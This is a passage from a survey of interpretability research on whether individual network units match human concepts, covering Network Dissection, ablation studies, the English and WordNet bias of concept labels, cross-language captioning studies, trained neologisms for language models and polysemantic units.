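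They then repeated the experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduced the number of matched units in a standard ResNet-50, made no difference in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and increased the number in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no ReLU there. The last two networks had far fewer matched units than the first before rotation. A network with a low score may therefore still have human concepts, but along directions other than its individual units.

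Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5%, against 50.0% without it). They suggested that the technique lets the network rotate its activations freely as it learns.

### Removing units from a network

A unit that is active wherever there are trees may still have no effect on the output. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it changes what the network does with the concept. The 2017 version of Network Dissection tests only for activity, and Freiesleben finds even that evidence weak because the IoU threshold of 0.04 is low and unexplained, the best examples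 reach only about 0.3, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested the effect of removing units. They used a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and removed units from its last convolutional layer by forcing their output to zero, without retraining. For each kind of scene, they measured how well the network could still tell it from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much the removal of each one hurt accuracy on the training images, then removed whole groups and tested the network on other images. For "ski resort", the results were:

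| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance: 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Network Dissection had labelled the four most important units as detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by 3.6% on average.

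This shows that each class depends on a small group of units, but the team chose the group by its effect on accuracy, not by how well the units matched a concept. The connection with human concepts comes from the labels of the chosen units and from the finding that units important to many classes tended to have a higher IoU than units important to one class or none. A poorly matched unit may therefore still be important for recognising one kind of scene.

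The same study tests matching more directly in a network that generates pictures of churches, where Bau and colleagues did choose units by their IoU. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. This result meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for a group of units, though not for a single unit.

Freiesleben instead cites a 2018 study by some of the same researchers, in which removing units lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average. He infers that ResNet could probably lose all 37 of its airplane units and still recognise airplanes nearly as well. The larger effects in VGG-16 make that less certain, but they come from units selected because removing them lowered accuracy.

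His complaint about low scores is easier to answer, because a unit can be a fairly reliable sign that an airplane is present and still trace its outline poorly. One unit in VGG-16 matches "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. Using that unit alone, with a simple cut-off, Bau and colleagues separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

### Supervised and self-supervised networks

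Bau and colleagues also used Network Dissection in 2017 to compare ways of training. A supervised network learns from labels people have given to images. A self-supervised network gets its task from the data itself, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph, putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Nearly all the networks they compared used AlexNet's design or one derived from it.

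The network trained on the Places labels had the largest number of unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Their matches also reflected their training tasks. The network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, and some units in the sound network detected objects and parts. Bau and colleagues concluded that self-supervision is much weaker than labels at producing interpretable concepts.

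Part of this gap may also come from the origin of the labels. ImageNet, Places and much of Broden share WordNet's vocabulary, so the supervised networks learned from much the same categories that were later used to score them. A self-supervised network might group images by a regularity that no English noun describes, and doing so would not raise its Broden score. This explanation is an inference, and the 2017 comparison cannot test it because Bau and colleagues scored every network against the same list.

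Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to caption photographs, using five human captions for each, and it developed many object detectors. Captions are in English and full of names for objects, even though they don't come from a fixed list of WordNet nouns, so this result fits the objection. It fits equally well with the simpler idea that captions contain a lot of information about what is in a picture.

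Networks trained on Places had more object detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, although ImageNet's labels name objects. A simple version of the objection would predict the opposite. Bau and colleagues suggest that a network must recognise the objects in a scene to recognise the scene. The photographs may also have raised the count, since some of the ADE images in Broden come from Places.

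In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also asked whether object detectors emerge only because the scene labels already contain the distinctions needed to learn about objects. They looked for detectors in a network that had learned to generate pictures of kitchens without labels. One layer had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched object parts. A network can therefore develop units that fit human categories without labels. The finding does not show how many other categories the network developed, because the researchers again counted only matches with a fixed list.

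Later self-supervised methods did much better than those of 2017. *UniMoCo* (2021) applied Network Dissection to ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the photographs. The number of unique detectors was highest at 10% but showed no clear trend. The total number of detectors, including repeats, rose with the share of labels, but even the network trained with no labels had a higher total than a conventional supervised network. Training without labels therefore does not always produce the gap that Bau and colleagues found in 2017.

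WordNet influenced even this network, which was trained without labels. The ImageNet team had collected its training photographs by searching for WordNet nouns, and most of the photographs show one main object. Such a collection helps a network find the categories behind the searches as it learns to tell the pictures apart.

Other methods give conflicting results about which kind of training produces more interpretable networks. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) sorts a network's activations into clusters and measures how well labelled concepts predict them. Supervised networks scored higher than self-supervised ones such as DINO and MoCo-v3, among both convolutional networks and transformers. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024) describes networks with attributes proposed by a language model, and reports that self-supervised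 transformers separated these attributes better than supervised ones did, despite somewhat lower performance. The two studies use different measures as well as different vocabularies, so vocabulary may not explain the conflict. A direct test would score the same networks against several vocabularies, including some that do not come from WordNet or from English.

### Concepts missing from the list

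Bau and colleagues define interpretability by human concepts in general but measure it with those in the Broden dataset. They warned in 2017 that a unit matching a concept absent from the list "will not score well for interpretability". Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name. They also point out that a unit may respond to something more specific than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and score poorly for "chair". Another unit may represent a concept only in combination with other units, so a method that scores units one at a time will miss it.

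Network Dissection proposed adding missing concepts to future versions of Broden. This keeps the definition of interpretability and treats the gaps as a practical matter. It works well for ordinary objects that the annotators did not label often enough, but it is less clear how to add a concept that nobody has a word for.

The list of concepts did grow, but most of the additions were parts of objects. For their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's human annotations with a program that labels the regions of an image, and scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. The program recognised 335 kinds of object, compared with 584 in Broden, but 1,452 kinds of part, most of which came from dividing each object into top, bottom, left and right halves. This restored some of the information about position that Broden had dropped, but the halves still belonged to objects already on the list.

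### Räz's assessment

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) asks what a match allows a researcher to conclude. On his account, having a concept requires only certain abilities, not a mind or consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its meaning, which includes relations such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur.

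Räz thinks Network Dissection and TCAV provide evidence that networks learn some of these relations. For example, a network trained to recognise airfields and hangars seems to acquire something like the concept of an airplane and use it for both kinds of scene, although no label mentions airplanes. That would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised which pictures go with which label.

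He is more doubtful that the methods can identify which concept a network has learned. Network Dissection picks the best candidate from a fixed list, and every candidate on the list may be wrong. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this argument about scientific explanations in general. For a unit labeled a lamp detector, "lamp" fits better than the other concepts in Broden, but the unit may still respond to a category that Broden lacks.

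Letting people name the active regions themselves removes the need for the list, but the same region of a picture fits many descriptions, a difficulty Räz takes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may have detected a shiny tube with horizontal bars. TCAV's users can choose examples that rule out some of the alternatives, but any limited set of examples will fit more than one concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a set in which every basketball is orange and nothing else is, so the resulting vector may represent "orange".

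Räz suggests checking whether methods with different weaknesses find the same concept. He proposes combining TCAV with feature visualisation, which needs no labelled examples because it generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. By the same reasoning, agreement between TCAV and Network Dissection would be weaker evidence if both used Broden. He also suggests testing the methods on artificial images of animals in which intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, are labelled along with the animals themselves. Researchers would then know more about what a network could have learned from the images, but they would first need a principled way to choose which intermediate concepts to label.

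## The view that the categories reflect one language and a few annotators

Every class in Broden corresponds to an English word, and one annotator chose most of the names for its objects. A unit may therefore match no class because it responds to a category that has a word in another language, or one that another annotator would have marked. Three claims support this view, and each needs its own evidence: category boundaries differ between languages, some things have a word in one language but not in another, and people who look at the same picture differ in what they think is worth naming.

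### Colour boundaries

Broden's 11 colour labels are the English terms that Berlin and Kay classed as basic in 1969. They defined a basic colour term as one that is normally a single word, applies to things of any kind, comes readily to mind and does not name a shade of another basic colour. "Light blue" does not qualify because English speakers think of it as a kind of blue. Russian speakers have no everyday word that covers all blues, so they choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones, much as English speakers choose between "pink" and "red".

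*Russian Blues Reveal Effects of Language on Color Discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this boundary affects anything besides speech. Russian and English speakers saw three blue squares, one above the other two, and picked the lower square identical to the upper one. The squares came in 20 shades from light to dark. Each participant also sorted the shades into lighter and darker blues, which showed where that person put the boundary.

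Russian speakers were faster when the two lower squares fell on opposite sides of their boundary than when both fell on the same side. English speakers showed no such advantage. The Russian speakers lost the advantage when they silently rehearsed a string of digits during the task, but kept it when they held a spatial pattern in memory. The advantage therefore seems to depend on using language during the task.

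If Russian speakers had drawn up Broden's colour list, it would probably have had at least 12 entries, with the pixels now labelled "blue" split between two of them. But the experiment is weak evidence that Russian and English speakers see blues differently, since both groups could tell the shades apart and rehearsing a string of digits removed the effect.

### Things without an English word

A lexical gap is a meaning that one language has a word for and another does not. Spanish speakers use *dedo* for both fingers and toes. English speakers understand this category but have no everyday word for it, so they need a phrase.

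Whether categories from another language's wordnet (a database modelled on the English WordNet) would solve this problem depends on how its builders made it. Piek Vossen, who led EuroWordNet, a 1990s project covering several European languages, distinguished two methods. In one, the "expand" model, the builders start with the English synsets, translate the words in them and keep the links between them. Professional translators made FinnWordNet this way, so it has Finnish words for English categories. A Finnish category with no English equivalent is missing unless someone adds it later.

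In the "merge" model, builders first describe the vocabulary of their own language and then link it to the English WordNet. The team behind plWordNet, a Polish wordnet, worked this way. If a Polish synset has no English equivalent, they can link it to a more general English one as a subtype, and the Polish category remains in the database. Only wordnets built this way can be expected to supply many categories that English lacks.

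Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, decided against using existing wordnets because many are translations from English. They asked native speakers instead. For each of five languages, they hired five people to list things that are common in their culture, with 5 to 10 entries for each of 18 topics, such as birds, clothing, sport and musical instruments. The topics came from a database that linguists use to compare vocabularies around the world. Each entry was normally a link to a Wikipedia page. The researchers kept the five most popular concepts in each topic, or more if there was a tie, and dropped any that only one person had chosen. They called the resulting dataset MaRVL, and found that the English WordNet lacked about a fifth of its concepts:

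| Language | Concepts chosen | Share not in the English WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 86 | 30.2% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 94 | 27.7% |
| Turkish | 90 | 21.1% |
| Indonesian | 96 | 18.8% |
| Swahili | 88 | 8.0% |
| All five | 454 | 21.1% |

The missing concepts include *yağlı güreş* (Turkish oil wrestling), *siheyuan* (a Chinese house built around a courtyard) and dosa (a South Indian pancake). Not all of the 21.1% missing from WordNet are also missing from English. "Dosa", for example, appears in general English dictionaries.

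The percentages also depend on how the researchers collected the concepts. They note that languages with few online resources may lack Wikipedia pages for some concepts. This could partly explain the low figure for Swahili, although annotators could write in a name if they found no page.

Liu and colleagues also matched ImageNet's 1,000 competition classes to Wikipedia pages and counted the languages in which each page exists. Most classes had pages in 30 languages or fewer. The MaRVL concepts tended to have pages in more languages, even though each came from speakers of a single language. ImageNet's narrow reach across languages may therefore have as much to do with its very specific classes, such as "Blenheim spaniel", as with its origin in English.

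### What people mention in a picture

People may also not use a word that their language has. In a presentation of MaRVL, Liu and colleagues show a photograph that one annotator described in English as an unusual-looking vehicle. A Dutch annotator recognised it as a street organ. English has the term "street organ", so the descriptions differed because the two annotators were familiar with different things.

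Ye, Santy and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, measured such differences on a larger scale. They used Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photographs from around the world with captions by speakers of 36 languages, and selected English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They translated the captions into English with GPT-4 and used another language model to extract the objects in each caption, their attributes (such as "red") and the relations between them (such as "on"). For each photograph, they combined captions in one language and counted the different items, then did the same with captions in three languages. The averages were:

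| | Captions in one language | Captions in three languages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 2.98 | 4.35 | 46.0% |
| Relations | 1.77 | 2.94 | 66.1% |
| Attributes | 1.78 | 2.97 | 66.8% |

Many of the additional objects were in the background or were parts of larger things, such as one key on a keyboard. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations and judged that it preserved 98.4% of the important visual information.

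The increases come partly from having more annotators, not only from language. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, another study of the same photographs, Berger and Ponti (2025) point out that the captions for each language came from only two annotators. Captions in three languages therefore draw on more people than captions in one, and different people notice different things even if they share a language.

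A smaller experiment by Ye and colleagues gives a better idea of the effect of language. Ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan captioned the same 30 pictures. Combining English captions with Japanese ones gave 8.4% more objects, 7.7% more relations and 6.5% more attributes than combining them with other English captions. For a picture of luggage beside some tables, the English captions shown in the paper mention only the luggage, tables and jackets, while all three Japanese captions mention a man. These differences are far smaller than the 46% to 67% in the main study, and each group had only ten people.

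Berger and Ponti asked which kinds of thing people mention in different languages. They analysed 31 of the 36 languages, leaving out five for which machine translation is poor. They translated the captions into English and mapped the nouns to WordNet synsets under 25 broad categories, such as animals, buildings and clothing. They also checked by hand which categories each photograph showed. They then calculated each category's saliency, which is the share of a picture's captions that mention the category or something below it in WordNet's tree. For a photograph of Balinese dancers, both Indonesian captions refer to a dancer but only one of three Dutch captions does, so the saliency of "dancer" is 1 in Indonesian and 1/3 in Dutch.

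Saliency varied most between languages for the sky, followed by plants and mountains. Languages spoken near each other, or descended from a common ancestor, tended to have somewhat similar saliencies, though the correlations were weak (0.34 for geography and 0.26 for ancestry). To compare English and Japanese with less influence from individual annotators, Berger and Ponti used a much larger dataset of about 120,000 pictures, with roughly five captions per picture in each language. Japanese captions mentioned visible clothing about twice as often as English ones, but writing implements only about half as often.

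A unit's score can depend on what annotators leave out. If they rarely label the sky, a unit that responds to the sky will be active at many pixels without a "sky" label, and its IoU for "sky" will be low. ADE's annotator outlined whole scenes, however, which leaves less room for such omissions than writing a one-sentence caption does.

The mapping to WordNet can also hide differences. Berger and Ponti warn that a translator may replace a category that English lacks with a more general one. If a caption names a specific Tamil dish and the translator writes only "food", the analysis counts it the same way as an English caption that mentions food. The study can therefore show that speakers of different languages mention an English category more or less often, but it cannot detect a category that exists only in the other language. Ye and colleagues have a similar problem because they also translated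 everything into English and used WordNet distances to decide when two words meant the same thing.

*A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) argues that captions translated from English keep the perspective of English speakers even when the words are German or Japanese. The paper describes a method for rewriting such captions using a small number of native speakers' descriptions. Adding the rewritten captions to a model's training data improved its mean recall by up to 3.5 points when finding pictures from German and Japanese text.

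### Objects grouped by function

Datasets can also differ in the property they use to group things. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) groups household objects by what people do with them. It starts with Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries whose monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671. Dollar Street sorts its photographs into topics such as "bed" and "toothbrush", but the objects within a topic vary a great deal. The photographs under "bed" include a straw mat in Malawi and a charpai, a traditional woven bed, in Nepal.

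The researchers had language models describe the function of each topic, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", and identify the object in each picture. They also asked 21 people in seven countries whether the descriptions fitted a sample of the pictures, and they said yes 90% of the time. When a language model compared the objects with the original topic names, it found a mismatch 38% of the time on average.

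Nwatu and colleagues then tested both kinds of label with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions that scores how well a text fits a picture. For each topic, they retrieved as many pictures as the topic contains and calculated recall, the share of the topic's pictures that CLIP found. With the topic names, recall was higher for pictures from richer homes. Labels that described the function narrowed this gap by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, the gap narrowed by 11 points.

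However, overall recall fell. When the prompt described an object that cleans dishes, CLIP often returned images of dishes and cutlery. Prompts with both the name and the function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", improved recall for lower-income homes but slightly reduced it for higher-income ones.

They also searched the class lists of seven well-known datasets for the 100 rarest objects in their new labels, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 8 of them. Open Images, with nearly 20,000 classes, includes 61, and 34 appear in none of the seven datasets. These objects have English names or descriptions, so they are missing because the dataset makers chose other things, not because English lacks words for them.

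Grouping by function would also change what counts as a match for a unit. A unit that responded to beds, charpais and straw mats would fit "object that provides a place to sleep" well but might score poorly for "bed". A network might not develop such a unit from pictures alone, because a bed and a straw mat look very different. The new labels are still English phrases, and the researchers selected the main functions for their atlas from an anthropologist's list of activities found in all human societies.

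### What languages have in common

The main reply to this view, suggested by that list of shared activities, is that people everywhere live among many of the same things and group them in similar ways. Colour is a good test of this reply because languages seem to differ most in how they name it. In *Resolving the Question of Color Naming Universals*, Kay and Regier (2003) analysed how speakers of 110 languages, mostly from non-industrial societies, named a standard set of colour samples. The centres of the named categories clustered far more closely across languages than in randomly shifted versions of the data, and many clusters were near the colours that English speakers name. Russian fits this pattern quite well, since its two words for blue divide a region that English also recognises as a category.

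The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued in 1976 that people prefer to name objects at a middle level of generality, called the basic level. People usually say "chair" rather than "furniture" or "armchair". Chairs have similar shapes, parts and uses, while pieces of furniture have much less in common. If basic categories follow similarities in the world, a network that learns from pictures could arrive at them without any information about English.

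Berger and Ponti's findings support this reply. In all 31 languages, most of the things people mentioned were at middle depths in WordNet, between levels 5 and 10. Speakers of every language mentioned animals, food and people often, and jewellery and watches rarely. In all 31 languages, people also named more things in photographs from Japanese-speaking places than in photographs from English-speaking places. The content of a picture therefore has a consistent effect on its description across languages.

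The result about depth is the least convincing of these. WordNet has few synsets at its highest and lowest levels, so even nouns chosen at random would tend to fall in the middle. Annotators in every language were also all told to name objects as specifically as was practical, and the translation into English could remove some of the remaining differences. Liu and colleagues mention that Tzeltal Maya speakers in Mexico use more specific names for plants than American students do, which is a known exception to a universal basic level.

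In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Malt, Sloman and colleagues avoided the problem of translation by having speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentine Spanish name objects in photographs and sort the photographs by similarity. The objects were 60 household containers, such as bottles and jars. The names divided the containers quite differently in each language, but the three groups largely agreed in their sorting. People can therefore share a sense of what resembles what even when their vocabularies differ. If a network's units follow resemblance, the boundaries of "bottle" in any one language may be a poor guide to them, and replacing English labels with Spanish ones would not necessarily help.

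MaRVL's annotators chose 454 concepts for their own cultures without consulting WordNet, and WordNet contained 358 of them. The other 96 show that the English list has real omissions, especially for Tamil and Chinese. Overall, the evidence makes a local vocabulary a plausible explanation for missing foods, sports, buildings and shades of colour. It gives much less reason to think that a list made in another language would lack most of Broden's common objects, such as dogs, cars and trees.

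### From descriptions to units

All of this evidence concerns people and datasets. None of these studies found a unit that lacked an English label but matched a category from another language. This matters because people can describe a picture differently without seeing different categories in it, and a model can likewise produce different descriptions without representing different categories.

Ye and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, for captions in five languages. Combining languages again increased the number of objects, relations and attributes mentioned. The captions differed even though the part of LLaVA that processes the picture produces the same activations whatever the language of the question.

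Liu and colleagues also tested models that had been trained on English data to judge whether a statement about a pair of pictures was true. The models were right about 60% to 65% of the time on MaRVL's Chinese statements, which people had translated into English, and about 72% of the time on a similar English test. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute most of this gap to unfamiliar concepts. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the models had no units for those concepts or had units that they failed to use.

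Liu and colleagues ran the Chinese pictures and pictures from the English test through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then plotted the results so that pictures with similar activations appeared close together. The English pictures usually formed clearer clusters, many of them for breeds of dog. They caution that the network's training on ImageNet may have shaped these clusters. If so, a network trained on photographs collected by searching for English nouns may have few units for Tamil or Chinese categories, and an English inventory may suit the network better than it suits speakers of those languages. To find out whether an unlabelled unit responds to *goluboy* or to dosas, a researcher has to score that unit against pictures with those labels.

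## The views that a unit may hold a category without a word, or no single category

If no English label fits a unit, a word from another language might. But the unit may respond to a category that no language has named, or to no single category, and in either case a longer list of existing words would not help. Both explanations can apply to the same network. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people use and some that they don't, but do not store them in individual units. If the category is unnamed, a researcher can try to learn it from examples. If there is no single category, the researcher has to study the unit together with others.

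### Categories that nobody has named

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers need new words (neologisms) to understand AI systems. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. Some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those in the overlap may differ on close inspection. Hewitt and Kim had earlier helped to develop control tasks and TCAV, both of which start from labels that people supply.

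Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. Its activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, so the OpenAI researchers named it after the human concept. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine". The unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out yet, and a familiar word makes it easy to stop looking for them.

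They assume, without trying to prove it, that human and machine concepts differ. Some support comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a well-known case, noise too faint for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben cites a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded that classifiers use patterns that people ignore but that reliably predict the right class in ordinary photographs. For instance, a network might recognise sweaters by a typical texture, while people rely on the shape. A unit that responds to such a texture could help the network yet match none of Broden's 47 texture words. TCAV could not find it either, because a user would first have to collect examples of the texture.

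It is an open question whether people could learn to understand these patterns, but board games offer a more hopeful case. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with a move against the champion Lee Sedol and went on to win the game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflected a general pattern that people still do not understand. They also describe a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. The study looked for concepts that were new to people but that people could learn, whereas earlier research on chess engines had looked for concepts that players already knew, such as king safety. Schut and colleagues found such concepts in AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four leading grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title.

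This is the best evidence that a network can have a useful concept that human experts lack and can still acquire, but it comes from only four people, whom the researchers chose because they were already close to the limits of human chess knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues likewise argue that a new word helps only if the concept is within the learner's reach. The result also shows that the set of human concepts can change. By Freiesleben's definition, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively, so a concept from AlphaZero would become human once a grandmaster could explain it to a colleague.

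### New words for a language model

Hewitt and colleagues also tested a way of adding words to a language model. The model turns every word it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word *w* with its own embedding, $E_w$, and write prompts that contain it. For each prompt *x* they supply a response they want, $y_c$, and one they don't want, $y_r$. They then adjust the new embedding to minimise a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that falls as the model comes to favour the wanted response:

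$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

The expectation is an average over the dataset *D* of prompts and responses. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

They trained three such words for Google's language model Gemma. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as "ensure that the response is between 400 and 600 words". On new requests, Gemma never met the length limits when the prompt used "ensure", but met them much more often when it used the trained word.

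Another word stood for diversity. The researchers used a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write a series of different answers to each request, and trained the word to make Gemma favour each answer over the previous one. They tested it with a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Ordinary Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so its chance is about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word made the guesses more varied and raised the chance substantially.

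Length and diversity are human concepts with English names, so these two experiments show that a new word can control a model, but not that the model has concepts without names. The remaining word comes closer to showing that. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word for "good" on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They then asked for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", and had Gemma score 50 of each. The "extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, and the "extremely not good" answers averaged 3.2. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely good" answer was effusive and richly worded, and the "extremely not good" one was a refusal. The training included no negated phrases, so the model had combined the new word with "not" sensibly.

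The word captures part of what Gemma scores highly, but the scores are not far apart, and Gemma tends to give nearly everything a 4. People can also describe much of the difference in plain English by saying that Gemma prefers enthusiastic answers to refusals. The experiment therefore gives a machine's standard a short name but does not show that existing words could not describe it. It also concerns the model's overall behaviour, and the researchers did not connect any of the three words to a particular unit.

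### Whether new words are necessary

One objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poems and code, so they seem to share more of our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but should widen once machines can do things that people cannot. They also expect adversarial examples to persist.

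The objection concerns models becoming more like people, and there is some evidence that models at least resemble each other. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 directions each on two large models that turn texts into vectors, one from Google and one based on Meta's Llama. About 11,000 directions in one had a close match in the other, judged by which texts activated them. Examples include trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code, all of which people can name. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that any system, human or machine, that has to describe many situations using only a few concepts at a time will tend towards the same concepts. However, the matches cover less than a tenth of the directions, and models may also agree with each other because they were trained on human writing.

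Another objection is that a long description can replace a missing word. English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, but English speakers can explain it as a feeling of warmth and cosiness, often in company. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would often be too long to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses, and could not form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

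With this reply they give up the stronger claim that some machine concepts cannot be described in language. They argue for new words because short names are convenient and easy to combine. A phrase may therefore be enough for a unit that Broden leaves unlabelled. "The front legs of an animal" is not a label in Broden, but a researcher would understand from it what a unit responds to. A unit would need a new word only if people often had to refer to its category and every phrase for it was clumsy.

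Researchers who look for "unknown" concepts in a model usually mean concepts that they did not specify beforehand, even if those concepts are familiar. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), who explain in a footnote that they use the word this way, argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding such concepts. In tests where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, simpler methods often do better. A sparse autoencoder can instead help answer an open question, such as which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline. The answer might be a familiar concept such as "surprise". Peng and colleagues define a concept by a description in ordinary language, so their approach can find a concept nobody expected, but it would count a direction that nobody can describe as uninterpretable.

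### Units without a single category

All of this assumes that the unit has a category. In a distributed code, each category corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns. Suppose a layer has four units and uses a different pair for each category, which allows six categories. Dogs turn on units 1 and 2, cars turn on 1 and 3, and lamps turn on 1 and 4. Unit 1 is polysemantic because it responds to all three, which have nothing in common. A new word would not help describe unit 1, but the layer as a whole separates all six categories.

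Whether Network Dissection labels a polysemantic unit depends on how many things the unit responds to. If a unit is active at 30,000 pixels, spread evenly over three kinds of object that each cover 60,000 pixels of the dataset, its IoU with each is 10,000 / 80,000, or 0.125. This passes the 0.04 threshold, so the unit is labelled with one of the three. If the same 30,000 pixels are spread evenly over ten such kinds, the IoU with each is 3,000 / 87,000, or about 0.034, and the unit stays unlabelled even though every active pixel lies on an object that has a label in Broden.

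Images generated by feature visualisation can reveal several responses of this kind. Chris Olah and colleagues applied the method to one unit three times, with slightly different settings, and got images that resembled cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. They called the unit polysemantic. Freiesleben doubts that the images support even this conclusion. They depend on the starting point, the exact goal and the random seed, and people tend to find familiar things in strange, ambiguous pictures. On this view, the description "cats, cars and bees" may reflect the viewer's vocabulary as much as a single label would.

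In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued more broadly that research of this kind relied on intuition and striking pictures when it should have tested falsifiable hypotheses. They also advised being more sceptical of an explanation the more intuitive it feels. In another study that year, which Freiesleben summarises, they tested whether networks need units that respond mainly to one class by adding a term to the training objective that could encourage or discourage such units. Discouraging them sometimes improved the network's performance, and encouraging them made it worse.

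A network can therefore work well without units devoted to single classes, so there is no reason to assume that every unlabelled unit has a hidden category. The experiment is less informative about concepts that cut across classes. A unit that responds to stripes on zebras, tigers and shirts would not favour one class, but "striped" would describe it well.

Freiesleben reads the results of Network Dissection as further evidence that single units are the wrong place to look for concepts. He points to the low IoU scores and stresses that only a small fraction of ResNet's units reach an IoU of 0.04 for any concept. Many concepts also match several units; ResNet, for example, has 37 airplane units. He says he would be convinced otherwise by a network in which single units respond to human concepts and removing those units destroys what the network does with the concepts.

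His argument is strong against the assumption that a label reveals a unit's function, but it does not establish that unmatched units have no category. A low IoU can also come from a concept missing from the list or from the coarse activation map, and a network could have 37 units for one concept as backups for each other. People could also interpret most of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

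### Sparse autoencoders and the search for basic categories

If units are polysemantic, the categories might still exist as directions. Researchers began training sparse autoencoders on language models partly because they hoped each direction, or feature, would stand for one thing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) applied Freiesleben's two criteria, activity and effect on the output, to such features in Llama 3.1 8B.

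Some features met both criteria. One in the model's 18th layer responded to words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee, where before it had written about margaritas. But another feature, which a language model had labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. The feature seems to respond to the letters "coff", so it has a single category, although the label was wrong.

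Ronge and colleagues also found many features that they could not meaningfully interpret. Neither the texts that activated these features nor the effects of changing them matched their labels. They chose examples by hand, so their study cannot show how common such features are. A mismatch may also arise because the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong, or the method of changing the feature failed.

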